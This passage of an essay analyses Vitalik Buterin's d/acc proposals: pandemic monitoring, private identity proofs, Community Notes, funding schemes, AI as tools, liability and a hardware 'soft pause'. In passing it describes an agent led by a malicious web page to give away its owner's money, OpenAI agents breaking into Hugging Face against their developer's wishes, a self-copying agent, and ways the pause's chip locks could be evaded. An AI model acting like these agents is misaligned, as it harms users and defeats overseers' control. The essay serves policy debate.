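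Wastewater monitoring depends less on what people choose to report. Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill, and one laboratory sample can cover a whole district. The sample mixes waste from thousands of people, so officials can learn little from it about any one person. In 2022, British health officials repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although nobody there had reported paralysis. They offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine.

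Polio was an easy case because the laboratory knew what to look for. The usual test copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure, so it can only find viruses that contain that stretch. Buterin points out that a modified Covid virus would therefore be much easier to detect than something entirely new. To find a new virus, a laboratory has to read large amounts of the genetic material in the sewage, most of it from harmless bacteria, and look for an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common.

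Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a country tested 1,000 sites every week and each test had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it would get about 52 a year. Officials would need a quick second test, or people would learn to ignore the warnings.

Buterin wants many independent groups to do this monitoring, so that no government could hide an outbreak. Analyzing social media suits this goal better than testing sewage, because a city controls access to its sewers. But social media companies can also restrict access to their data, so neither method is fully independent.

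Buterin wants people around the world to have a vaccine within a month of someone identifying a virus. He wants the vaccines to be open-source, so that anyone may use and check their design and production methods. He favours nasal vaccines that people can give themselves, because they need no trained staff and might stop the virus where it enters the body. He says the first Covid vaccines reduced symptoms but did little to prevent transmission. He also imagines a machine in every village that prints vaccines from published instructions.

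Covid suggests that publishing a vaccine design quickly is easier than getting the vaccine to people. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing, authorising and starting to distribute it took another eleven months. Open designs help most after that, when factories in many countries could start production without waiting for a licence. They also let outside scientists look for mistakes, which might make people more willing to take the vaccine.

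To meet Buterin's deadline, researchers would have to do most of the testing before a pandemic began. Flu vaccines already work roughly this way, because regulators let manufacturers update the strains each year without repeating every large trial. The same approach could work for a nasal vaccine whose basic design had already proved safe and effective against related viruses, but it would be much riskier for a new kind of virus. Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines in 2025, but only trials can show whether they prevent disease.

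The village vaccine printer would itself be dangerous if it could also make harmful genetic material. Its makers could program it to refuse dangerous sequences, but someone would have to choose which sequences to block and keep the list up to date, so a defence intended to spread power would again depend on a central authority.

### Private proof of identity

Buterin argues that computer security has improved more than people realise. Anyone who could break into the right accounts could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. This is reasonable evidence that careful people can protect valuable secrets, but weaker evidence that ordinary users can, because they lose money to mistakes and fraud even when nobody breaks the underlying cryptography.

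Some of the progress comes from limiting the damage an attack can do. Web browsers keep sites away from the files on the computer, and many phones store secrets on a separate chip that stays protected even if a hacker takes over the rest of the phone. Buterin also hopes that AI will help programmers write software without exploitable bugs.

He is most enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. In a standard example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that they differ without saying which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about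 one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

The proofs Buterin wants to use replace this repeated questioning with one short file that a computer can check. His example uses passports, many of which contain a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature that only the issuing government can create. A person who wanted to vote in an anonymous online poll could read the chip with a phone. The phone would check the signature and combine the passport data with the name of the poll to produce an identification number. It would then send the poll this number and a proof that it was correctly produced from a valid passport, without sending the passport data.

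If the same person tried to vote again, the phone would produce the same number, and the poll would reject the second vote. A different poll would receive a different number, so the two organisers could not tell that the same person had voted in both. Websites could use a similar check to keep out automated attacks. Buterin complains that websites now make people identify pictures of fire hydrants, especially people who protect their privacy or live in countries that richer ones distrust.

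People already use such proofs on a small scale. Hundreds of residents of Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro, used an app called Zupass to prove they lived there and vote anonymously. Thousands later used it for tickets to an Ethereum conference. The software is therefore practical, but hardly anyone has a reason to cheat in a conference poll, and an election would attract much more determined attackers.

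The system also depends on how governments issue passports. A proof can show that a government signed a passport, but not that the holder exists. A government that wanted to influence a foreign poll could sign a million false passports, and every one would pass the check. It might also keep a copy of its citizens' passport data and use it to recalculate their supposedly anonymous numbers, unless the system added a secret that the government did not have. People with two nationalities can vote twice if they have two valid passports, and people without a passport can't vote.

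Buterin suggests accepting other evidence, such as owning a certain amount of cryptocurrency. That avoids relying on governments but favours the rich. If each identity required holding 100 dollars' worth, a person with a million dollars could have 10,000 identities without spending any of it. Combining several kinds of evidence would make cheating harder, but the system could still only be as trustworthy as the sources it accepted.

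### Community Notes

Large numbers of fake accounts also threaten Community Notes, Buterin's favourite example of information defence. On the social network X, users can write a note that corrects a post or adds context, and other users rate whether it is helpful. Community Notes selects notes that are approved by people who usually disagree with each other, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as true.

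The algorithm gives every note a score for helpfulness and every rater a score for friendliness, meaning how readily that person approves of notes in general. It also gives each note and each rater a polarity, a positive or negative number that represents their side in whatever disagreement divides the raters most. It then predicts each rating as

baseline + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity).

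The algorithm starts with the record of who rated which note and how, without labels for who is on the left or right, and searches for the scores that best fit all the ratings at once. If a rater and a note have polarities with the same sign, the last term is positive, and the algorithm attributes some of the approval to their being on the same side. The note's helpfulness score captures the remaining approval, and X displays the note if that score is high enough.

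A simplified example, without the baseline and friendliness, shows how the algorithm differs from a majority vote. Suppose 1,000 raters have a polarity of +1 and 200 have a polarity of −1. If 90 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one approve of a partisan note, it has 920 supporters. If 60 percent of both groups approve of a factual note, it has 720. The partisan note would easily win a majority vote. But the algorithm can fit the partisan note's ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a polarity of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The factual note ranks higher because it has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a polarity of zero.

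Buterin examined the notes with the most extreme scores and told 80,000 Hours that the algorithm seemed to do what its designers intended. The notes with strong polarity were plainly partisan. One with high helpfulness corrected a post by the novelist Stephen King, who had written that Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day, though that was the figure for a month. The correction was politically convenient for people who thought the danger was exaggerated, but hard to dispute.

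This suggests that the algorithm selects sensible notes. It doesn't show whether the notes change what people believe or share, and a late note has little chance to do either. During the war in Gaza, some notes appeared only after a day, when the false posts had already spread. If, for example, half of a post's eventual readers saw it in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on, a note that appeared after a day would reach only about 6 percent of them. Even if it persuaded all of those readers, it would hardly change the post's overall effect. X has since made notes appear faster. Buterin also suggests giving more weight to raters who tend to predict what the consensus will be two days later.

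Most proposed Community Notes never appear because they don't get enough agreement between opponents. A true note will fail if one side refuses to accept it, which is most likely on the most divisive subjects. Community Notes is therefore better at correcting a wrong number or a fake photograph than at settling a political dispute. Supporters of d/acc may accept this limitation, since the alternative is an authority that decides what is true for everyone.

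Attackers can also exploit the requirement. Suppose someone creates 200 fake accounts that rate other notes the way the smaller group does, then uses them to reject the factual note. Approval on that side falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the note's helpfulness drops from 0.6 to 0.45, below that of the partisan note. Buterin reports concerns that large numbers of pro-Russian accounts have attacked notes about the war in Ukraine and got them taken down. Proofs that each rater is a different person would make such attacks much harder, which is a good reason to develop the two technologies together.

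Buterin also recommends prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and sells for 60 cents, traders collectively think the chance is about 60 percent. Markets can react within minutes, long before a Community Note could gather enough ratings, and people who are wrong lose money. But few people trade on obscure questions, so their prices are unreliable. Buterin hopes that AI traders will bet on these questions too.

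He admits that it is fair to accuse him of "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category of defence. Pol.is, for instance, finds points of agreement within a divided community, using a method similar to that of Community Notes. It helps well-meaning people reach a decision, which has little to do with stopping an attacker.

### Paying for open defences

Defences that anyone can copy are hard to sell, and much of the early money for them came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. In 2021, its creators sent Buterin a large share of the coins without his asking. He gave many of them to CryptoRelief, a group responding to India's Covid emergency. He expected the group to get at most 25 million dollars for them, but it got 470 million.

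CryptoRelief spent more than half of this in India, on the emergency and on medical research and infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a fund for protection against Covid and other airborne diseases, which must therefore have received less than 235 million dollars. That is under a twentieth of the 5 billion that Buterin thinks governments might need to spend on neglected defences against disease. Balvi requires every project to be open source, and has funded vaccine projects such as RaDVaC and PopVax, cheap rapid tests, better masks, air cleaning, research on long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which looks for signs of epidemics in public data.

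Balvi shows that one donor can support a neglected field quickly, but nobody can plan on another windfall like the one that paid for it. Buterin also wants funding methods that don't depend on a rich person's judgement, and he has worked on several.

One technology d/acc would speed up is quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants. It in effect pays a project a bonus for every pair of donors. If four people each give one dollar, the shared pool adds 12 dollars, two for each of the six pairs.

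Cheating becomes very profitable because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Someone who gives one dollar from each of 100 fake accounts creates 4,950 pairs and can claim 9,900 dollars from the pool by spending 100. Buterin's "pairwise bounded" version limits how much money any one pair can bring in across all projects. This stops a few colluding donors from draining the pool by giving ever larger sums, but an attacker can still add more accounts. Quadratic funding therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart, as Community Notes does.

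Even honest donors skew quadratic funding toward projects they have heard of. Buterin accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest. A team whose application has a million users can campaign for donations, but hardly anyone knows the volunteer who maintains a small piece of code inside that application.

Deep funding is meant to reach that volunteer by tracing which projects depend on which. Suppose donors award 1,000 dollars to an application. Jurors decide that 40 percent of its value comes from its own developers and 60 percent from two code libraries, one of which contributed twice as much as the other. The developers keep 400 dollars, the more important library gets 400, and the other gets 200. If the volunteer's code accounts for half the value of the less important library, the volunteer receives 100 of its 200 dollars without having to campaign.

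Deep funding could handle thousands of projects because AI models fill in the links that the jurors have no time to judge. However, a model rewarded for matching the jurors will also reproduce their mistakes. If the jurors know little about vaccine research, having a model copy their opinions won't make those opinions any better. The method is promising, but Buterin's essay reports no results from it.

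### Does d/acc favour Buterin's own industry?

Zero-knowledge proofs, prediction markets and these funding methods have close ties to Ethereum, so critics can reasonably ask whether d/acc is partly an advertisement for it. In a largely sympathetic article, the cryptocurrency news site Unchained said it was unsurprising that Buterin included blockchains among his defences, and that d/acc could look like a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism already common among Ethereum's supporters.

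Buterin replies that much of d/acc, including protection against disease, lies far outside the usual concerns of cryptocurrency. He agrees that d/acc extends the values of his industry, such as decentralisation and resistance to censorship, to other technologies. He also thinks the industry has practical advantages, because its members like to try new tools in groups and have a strong financial interest in secure software that everyone else could use too.

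Most of d/acc's defences would remain if blockchains disappeared. Air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines don't need them, and Community Notes runs on an ordinary company's computers. Computer scientists invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and a website could check a passport proof without a blockchain. Prediction markets such as Manifold and Metaculus also work without one, though they don't use real money. D/acc would lose some ways of moving money and sharing records without a central operator.

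The charge therefore fails against d/acc as a whole. It is stronger against Buterin's choice of examples, since a public health specialist would probably have spent less time on cryptocurrency wallets that warn their owners about scams. He has a financial interest in Ethereum's success, and people tend to notice problems that their own tools can solve. But he has been unusually frank about his industry's record. In a 2026 post quoted in Bankless' *Vitalik*, he wrote that Ethereum had recently played "a very limited role in making people's lives better". The liberating technologies he named in the same post were Starlink, AI models that people can run on their own computers, the messaging service Signal, and Community Notes, none of which depends on a blockchain.

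## Buterin's proposals for AI: tools, liability and a hardware pause

Air filters and secure software would help people survive an attack by an AI, but they don't limit what AI companies can build. Buterin also wants developers to build AI tools that people direct closely and, later, to link those tools to people's brains. In 2025, after critics in AI safety told him that defences might come too late, he proposed regulating AI through legal liability for harm and a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

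### From tools to merging

Buterin proposes three stages. Today, developers should build AI as a tool rather than as a highly autonomous agent. Next, they should bring people and machines closer with virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical signals in muscles, and brain-computer interfaces. Eventually, a superintelligence would combine machines and people.

A tool differs from an agent mainly in how long it works before someone can correct it. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred. If a person checks every step, she can fix each mistake before later steps depend on it. If the AI works through 200 steps alone, it has an 87 percent chance of making at least one mistake, and its later steps may depend on that mistake. In August 2025, Buterin complained that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible, according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes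 Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*. He argued that more human input makes the results better and safer, and he preferred open-weight models that are good at editing.

Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, compares the AI he wants to a bicycle, and the AI that large companies are building to a car whose passenger is supposed to fall asleep. Where people do use agents, he wants firm limits on what they may do. An agent that holds the key to someone's cryptocurrency account to buy coffee might read a malicious web page and give all the money away. It would be safer to let the agent spend up to 20 dollars on its own and make it ask its owner or a second, independent model to confirm anything above that. The second model is useful only if the same trick doesn't fool it too. Buterin says that the twenty or so leading models are more like three, because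 developers train them on the same data and on one another's outputs.

Buterin doesn't expect tools operated by hand to be enough forever. He thinks someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and that nobody typing instructions could keep up with it. Brain-computer interfaces would cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds, but most of the delay may come from the person's own thinking. If a decision takes ten seconds of thought and two seconds of reading and typing, a perfect interface saves only the two seconds. The later stages of his plan would therefore change the brain itself, first through biology and perhaps finally by copying minds onto computers.

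Buterin told 80,000 Hours that merging with AI might avoid three bad futures, namely extinction, a permanent dictatorship, and a comfortable life as the pets of machines. Wiblin wasn't sure that the last was bad. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't understand kept him safe, and thought he could enjoy something similar again. Buterin replied that many people want to matter as well as be comfortable, citing people who have made tens of millions of dollars and still work. Wiblin pointed out that such people are rare, though they appear often in the news. The disagreement doesn't have to be settled for everyone if people can choose whether to merge.

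### Competition from autonomous agents

Wiblin had two more serious objections. The first was that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, and brain-computer interfaces good enough to matter would probably take longer. The second was that even if they arrived in time, a merged person might be slower than an AI alone. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a bird, because the plane is so much more powerful that the bird would only get in the way. If merged people were slower, companies and armies would remove the human under the same pressure that led them to adopt AI.

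Buterin answered that intelligence is harder to specify than flight. An engineer can design a faster plane without knowing anything about society, but success in the human world depends on politics, deception and detecting deception, which people have evolved to handle. He added that developers already build AI around humans, since they train it on vast amounts of text and video that people made.

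The second half of this reply is weak. An AI that has learned from human writing doesn't necessarily need a human beside it. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the same program alone, but programs are now so good that a human partner adds very little. People do know better than any AI what they want, which is a reason for them to set the goal but doesn't require them to supervise every step.

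Buterin conceded much of the point. He called it a real fear that competition might later favour minds that are less and less conscious, even if people are useful for now. Wiblin concluded that the plan would work only if governments banned AI that operates without people, which he thought would be difficult.

Events in 2026 have strengthened both the objection and Buterin's worry. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July coordinated a difficult operation without anyone directing them, so autonomous agents can do work that people would struggle to supervise step by step. They also did something OpenAI never wanted. Companies are also preparing for agents to deal with one another. Coinspeaker (2026) reports the launch of a standard, written by the Ethereum Foundation with Google, Coinbase and others, that lets agents find, review and pay each other. Buterin admits that the AI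 he prefers is harder to scale to a value of ten trillion dollars within two years. Investors who want that growth will therefore fund agents unless something makes agents less attractive.

### What is wrong with "work on AGI"

In February 2026, someone known as Toly suggested that Buterin should "work on AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Buterin took it as a compliment but thought the phrase was a mistake. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* (2026), he thought it suggested doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, with the main difference being who ends up on top. He compared it to describing Ethereum as "working in finance", which is accurate but leaves out the reason for building it. Coinspeaker quotes him as wanting to be "choosing a positive direction rather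 than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

This argument depends on how much difference one researcher makes. Someone who helps a laboratory beat a rival by two months gives the world the technology two months early, but might bring forward a way to check what an AI has done by years if nobody else is working on it. The argument is persuasive about most AI research, but it is hard to reconcile with Buterin's fear that a self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent. Two months could then decide who holds power for a very long time, and a careful person would have a strong reason to want the careful laboratory to win. Buterin can reply that every competitor considers itself the careful one. That is a good reason to distrust them, but it would still matter which one won.

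The post gave two conditions for a good future. People must stay free and keep their power, whether the threat comes from AI or from other people, and the world must not "blow up", through a rogue superintelligence or through attacks that outpace defence. Buterin then suggested four kinds of work:

- People should be able to use AI privately, by running models on their own computers or by paying for a remote model without revealing that the same person sent each request.
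- AIs with different owners should be able to hire one another, leave deposits that they lose if they cheat, and settle disputes, so that not all cooperation between AIs happens inside one large company.
- A personal AI should check software and financial transactions for its owner, because hardly anyone has the time or skill to read the code.
- AI should help with prediction markets and group decisions that now demand more attention than people can give.

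The third is the most promising as a defence, because only experts have ever been able to follow the advice to "verify everything". But people must then trust their personal AI instead, and a household whose AI has a hidden flaw is no better off than before.

The second is hard to reconcile with his preference for tools. Ten days later, a developer called Sigil announced an agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that Buterin told Sigil this was wrong because it lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. Buterin said that this produces worthless content today and that, once AI is powerful, it raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for people. Yet an agent that can hire other agents has most of what Sigil's agent needs. The two can differ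 only in the limits on their authority, and someone who wants an agent without limits can use the same payment system.

### Who should pay for the damage

Liability could make such agents less attractive without a ban. Buterin came to this idea partly through his criticism of SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and existing models adapted at a cost of more than $10 million. It would have required developers to test these models for safety before release, and made developers liable for harm if they took too little care.

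Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. He objected instead that the bill suited the AI of one particular moment. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model, V3, for about 6 million dollars, a seventeenth of the threshold. That figure covers only the final training run, but the bill also counted training costs. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also do more of their computing when they answer a question, so training cost is a weaker measure of their capability. A legislature could lower the threshold every year, but it would always be reacting to the previous generation of models.

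Buterin's second complaint, which applies to nearly every law about AI, is that governments usually exempt their armies and the companies that supply them. He thinks the people most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence work for armies. He acknowledges that liability has the same gap. Its advantage is that it applies to damage caused by any kind of model, so it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

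Buterin would place liability on users first, because they decide what to do with an AI. A company liable for what its AI does will prefer one that does what its staff ask and nothing else. Buterin calls such AIs "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that people wear in Japanese comics. Putting liability on users also gives developers less reason to keep their models secret, demand identity documents or refuse service to whole countries.

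The standard objection to user liability is that many users have little money. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $5,000, which should deter anyone who gains less than that from using the agent. But a user with $100,000 can lose no more than that, so his expected loss is $10. Buterin replies that the typical customer of an AI company is big enough to be worth suing and will want a product that doesn't expose it to lawsuits. He still accepts that somebody with more money should share the liability.

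One candidate for liability is the deployer, the company that runs a model and sells access to it. A deployer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. There is no deployer when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. Buterin isn't much troubled by this, since he expects the most powerful models to be closed and thinks the rule would do little harm if they turn out to be open. But it would also do little good in that case, because no deployer could supervise how people use those models.

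Developers have the most influence over how safe a model is. Buterin likes the principle of a "tax" on control, under which people may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it, say 20 percent, for public purposes. This protects volunteers who publish code and can't know what strangers will do with it. But a company with a dangerous model could reduce its liability by publishing the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. The principle needs an exception for developers who knew a model was dangerous when they gave up control of it.

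His most original proposal is to make people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory might have a security flaw that it could fix for 10,000 dollars. The flaw carries a 1 percent chance of a break-in that would cost the laboratory 500,000 dollars and everyone else 5 million. The laboratory's own expected loss is 5,000 dollars, so leaving the flaw alone saves it money. If it were also liable for everyone else's losses, its expected loss would rise to 55,000 dollars and it would fix the flaw. The rule would give every hospital, power station and data centre a financial reason to buy the defences that d/acc supporters want, without a regulator choosing the products.

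It would also make victims of hacking liable. Under a strict version, a company that OpenAI's agents had broken into could have owed damages if the agents had used its computers to do something terrible. Courts could limit liability to owners who neglected reasonable precautions, but they would have to keep deciding what is reasonable as AI gets better at finding security flaws.

All four kinds of liability fail against the worst outcomes. No company could pay for a pandemic that cost ten trillion dollars, and damages beyond the point of bankruptcy give a company no further financial reason to be careful. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is a good way to prevent moderate disasters, but it prevents extreme ones only to the extent that the same precautions work against both. Buterin also doesn't want to apply liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would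 discourage small inventors.

### How the soft pause would work

Buterin would want the soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak, and governments would need to prepare it in advance. Manufacturers would fit a trusted chip to all new industrial AI hardware, the kind used in data centres, but not to consumer devices. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received digital signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties.

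The same signatures would work on any machine, so those that kept a data centre in Texas running would also work in Shanghai. To prevent the three bodies from secretly giving signatures to a favoured government, the chip could also require proof that the signatures had been published on a public blockchain. Nobody could then keep one machine running without also allowing all the others to run.

This answers a problem that Buterin had described to 80,000 Hours. People want a clear line that stops AI from destroying humanity, and another that stops the authority enforcing it from imposing its own politics. Nuclear inspectors had an advantage here because their powers covered little besides nuclear weapons. The three bodies' power would be similarly narrow, since they could stop everyone's machines but couldn't single out a critic's computer or exempt their friends' machines.

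The same feature makes the pause blunt. It would also stop the AI that hospitals and businesses run on industrial hardware, along with much of the research on how to control advanced AI, since researchers need large machines to run the models they study. Buterin argues that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The vaccine work of 2020 shows that urgency can greatly speed up research, but vaccine researchers could still use their laboratories, while many AI researchers would lose access to the machines they need.

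### What a cut in computing power would achieve

If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a cut of 90 percent undoes about 1.4 years of growth, and a cut of 99 percent undoes about 2.9 years. These figures are the logarithm of the cut (tenfold or hundredfold) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth, so the first is log 10 / log 5 and the second is log 100 / log 5.

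These figures exaggerate the effect on AI, because developers keep the better algorithms they have found in the meantime. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the computing has the same effect as tripling the number of machines. If algorithms improve that much every year, the combined growth from hardware and algorithms is fifteenfold a year, so the same cuts undo fewer years of growth.

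| | 90 percent cut | 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power undone | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Overall progress undone, counting algorithms | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Time for better algorithms alone to make up the loss | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

On these assumptions, by the end of a two-year pause with a 90 percent cut, AI developers could do almost as much with the remaining tenth of the hardware as they could with all of it at the start. A 99 percent cut would hold developers back for longer. The pause would probably also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers test new ideas on large machines, but nobody knows by how much.

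The end of the pause is a neglected danger. If factories kept producing chips for two years, developers might have 25 times as much hardware as before the pause when the signatures resumed, along with algorithms nine times as efficient. Their effective computing power could jump within weeks from the restricted level to 225 times the level before the pause. They would have reached the same level without a pause, but gradually, gaining experience along the way. Because the scheme permits all machines or none, the three bodies couldn't bring the hardware back a few data centres at a time. They would need a separate limit on how many chips companies make or install.

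### Could governments build it?

The lock would take years to become useful, because chips sold before the rule took effect would not have it. If the world's stock of AI hardware tripled every year and nobody retired old chips, it would take about 2.1 years to bring 90 percent of the hardware under the lock and 4.2 years to bring 99 percent. If the stock only doubled each year, it would take 3.3 and 6.6 years. Buterin was planning for the possibility that superintelligence might be five years away, so governments would have had to start requiring the lock almost immediately.

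Tampering is a harder problem. The lock would have to work against the machine's owner, who has physical possession, tools and plenty of time, whereas a phone's security chip mainly protects the owner from thieves. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers that relied on Intel's and AMD's security features. The attack required physical access, which anyone running a data centre has. A better chip might resist it, and random inspections might catch people who open their machines, but a government could keep the inspectors out.

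Buterin says that the goal is only to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent, so a few cheats wouldn't ruin the scheme. That is true if the cheats are scattered around the world, but much less so if one is well organised. Deeper cuts also increase the reward for cheating. After a 99 percent cut, a country that had secretly unlocked another 1 percent of the world's hardware would have as much computing power as everyone else put together.

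A simpler version would make owners register their hardware and verify its location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres from the sender. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate a chip's location. This could help inspectors find smuggled chips. They couldn't use it to see what a chip is computing or to stop it, so governments would still have to order each data centre to shut down. Buterin objects to such orders because he thinks governments would soon exempt their armies.

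He thinks the all-or-nothing lock would make those exceptions difficult. That is true for chips that already have the lock, but an army could order chips without one from the factory, and a country with its own chip industry could make them in secret. Exemptions would then be made at the factory instead of the data centre, which is still an improvement because few companies can make advanced chips and their factories are hard to hide.

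Nobody has said which three bodies should sign. Because all three must sign, one honest body can stop a dangerous AI even if the others have been bribed or threatened. But any one of them could also hold the world's data centres to ransom, or shut them down through incompetence. The scheme needs 156 signatures a year. If each has a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance of an accidental shutdown in any given year is still about 14 percent. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidents but slow the response to a real emergency.

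Buterin prefers this difficult cooperation to one country's dominance. He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its hardware. In late 2026 he also objected to a plan for safety-minded laboratories to get ahead and then press for a worldwide halt, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

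He also believes that the weekly connection would be so annoying that nobody would extend the scheme to consumer devices. This seems optimistic, since people already put up with games and office software that stop working without an internet connection. If consumer devices did stay exempt, a rogue AI could survive a pause on hijacked home computers, which would give it much less computing power but wouldn't need the signatures to run.

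Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less drastic way than a pause to slow AI by controlling hardware. AI companies would disclose how they use their hardware, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would then move much of the hardware away from making AI more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts the share used for making AI more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would benefit from this slowdown, and safety researchers would get more hardware. But an auditor would have to establish what the machines are doing, which is much harder than establishing that they are off. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share used for making AI more capable at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year, and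 they expect this to be insufficient unless a more durable agreement follows.

Buterin likewise calls liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He says that whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. That estimate is too pessimistic for training AI models. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each 20 times as fast as a laptop, is two million times as powerful as the laptop. Closing that gap in five years would take an eighteenfold improvement every year, and with a fourfold improvement every year it would take more than ten years. Five years is more plausible for running a finished model, which needs far less hardware. In either case, a pause only postpones the danger, and its value depends on what people build in the meantime.

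### D/acc as a partial slowdown

The soft pause makes d/acc partly a proposal to slow AI down, although Buterin would use it only after warning signs that he hasn't specified. According to a brief second-hand account from Coinlive, he went further in a March 2026 debate with Verdon, saying advanced AI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable.

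By November 2026, Buterin was also sympathetic to slowing data centre construction even without an emergency. American voters had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits or bans, and he disagreed with the angry reaction to the movement behind them. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, lists his reasons. He expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two. He thinks the world needs the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks. He also argues that each year of delay in AI would delay science by much less than a year, because many other things also limit its progress.

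The first claim is true only if algorithms improve AI at least as fast as new data centres would. If algorithms and hardware each triple effective computing power every year, four years of progress in algorithms alone gives the same 81-fold increase as two years of progress in both. If hardware would have grown fivefold a year instead, algorithms alone would need nearly five years to match those two years of combined progress. The delay would then be longer than Buterin says, leaving more time for defence.

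Buterin's point about science weakens the best argument against slowing AI, that people will die waiting for its benefits. A cure needs clinical trials as well as ideas, and trials take years however good the AI is. If AI would save ten million lives a year, a six-month pause that delayed cures by only two months would lead to about 1.7 million deaths, rather than the five million from a full six-month delay. Defences such as vaccines and cleaner air also depend mostly on things other than AI, so people could keep building them at nearly full speed while AI slowed down.

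This is a considerable change from Buterin's 2023 essay, in which he proposed no specific measure to slow AI down. He still rejects a permanent ban, and he would slow AI while speeding up almost everything that protects people from it. According to Coinlive, his remaining doubt is whether humanity can choose the eight-year path.

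## Defence-first programmes that do not insist on decentralisation

Many people who agree with Buterin about building defences don't require, as he does, that those defences spread power. Some invest in start-ups, some run AI companies, and some work for governments. Their programmes have far more money than projects that meet all of d/acc's conditions, and leave important decisions to a company, an investor or a ministry.

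### Def/acc at Entrepreneurs First

The programme closest to d/acc is def/acc, which Matt Clifford ran in London in 2024 at Entrepreneurs First, an investment company he co-founded. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) defines def/acc as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats they face, including pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. Clifford wrote that society can either "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield", by building better defences. He had just spent a year on AI policy for the British government, where he helped set up its AI Safety Institute and led the negotiations for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He thought strengthening the shield was what he could do from the private sector.

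Clifford called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation. His own example, missile defence, shows why this is too generous. He said that Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better, but Nielsen uses missile defence as an example of a defence that could make war more likely. Vaccines and pandemic detection, which Clifford also wanted, fit his description much better.

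Unlike most investors, Entrepreneurs First chooses people rather than companies, often before they have an idea or a co-founder, and pays their living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for both. It can then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million. It adds another $125,000 that turns into shares later, on the best terms the company offers anyone else who invests in the same way. If those terms valued the company at $5 million, the second payment would buy 2.5 percent, and Entrepreneurs First would own 10.5 percent before later investors diluted its share. The company then gets another 12 weeks of help with raising money.

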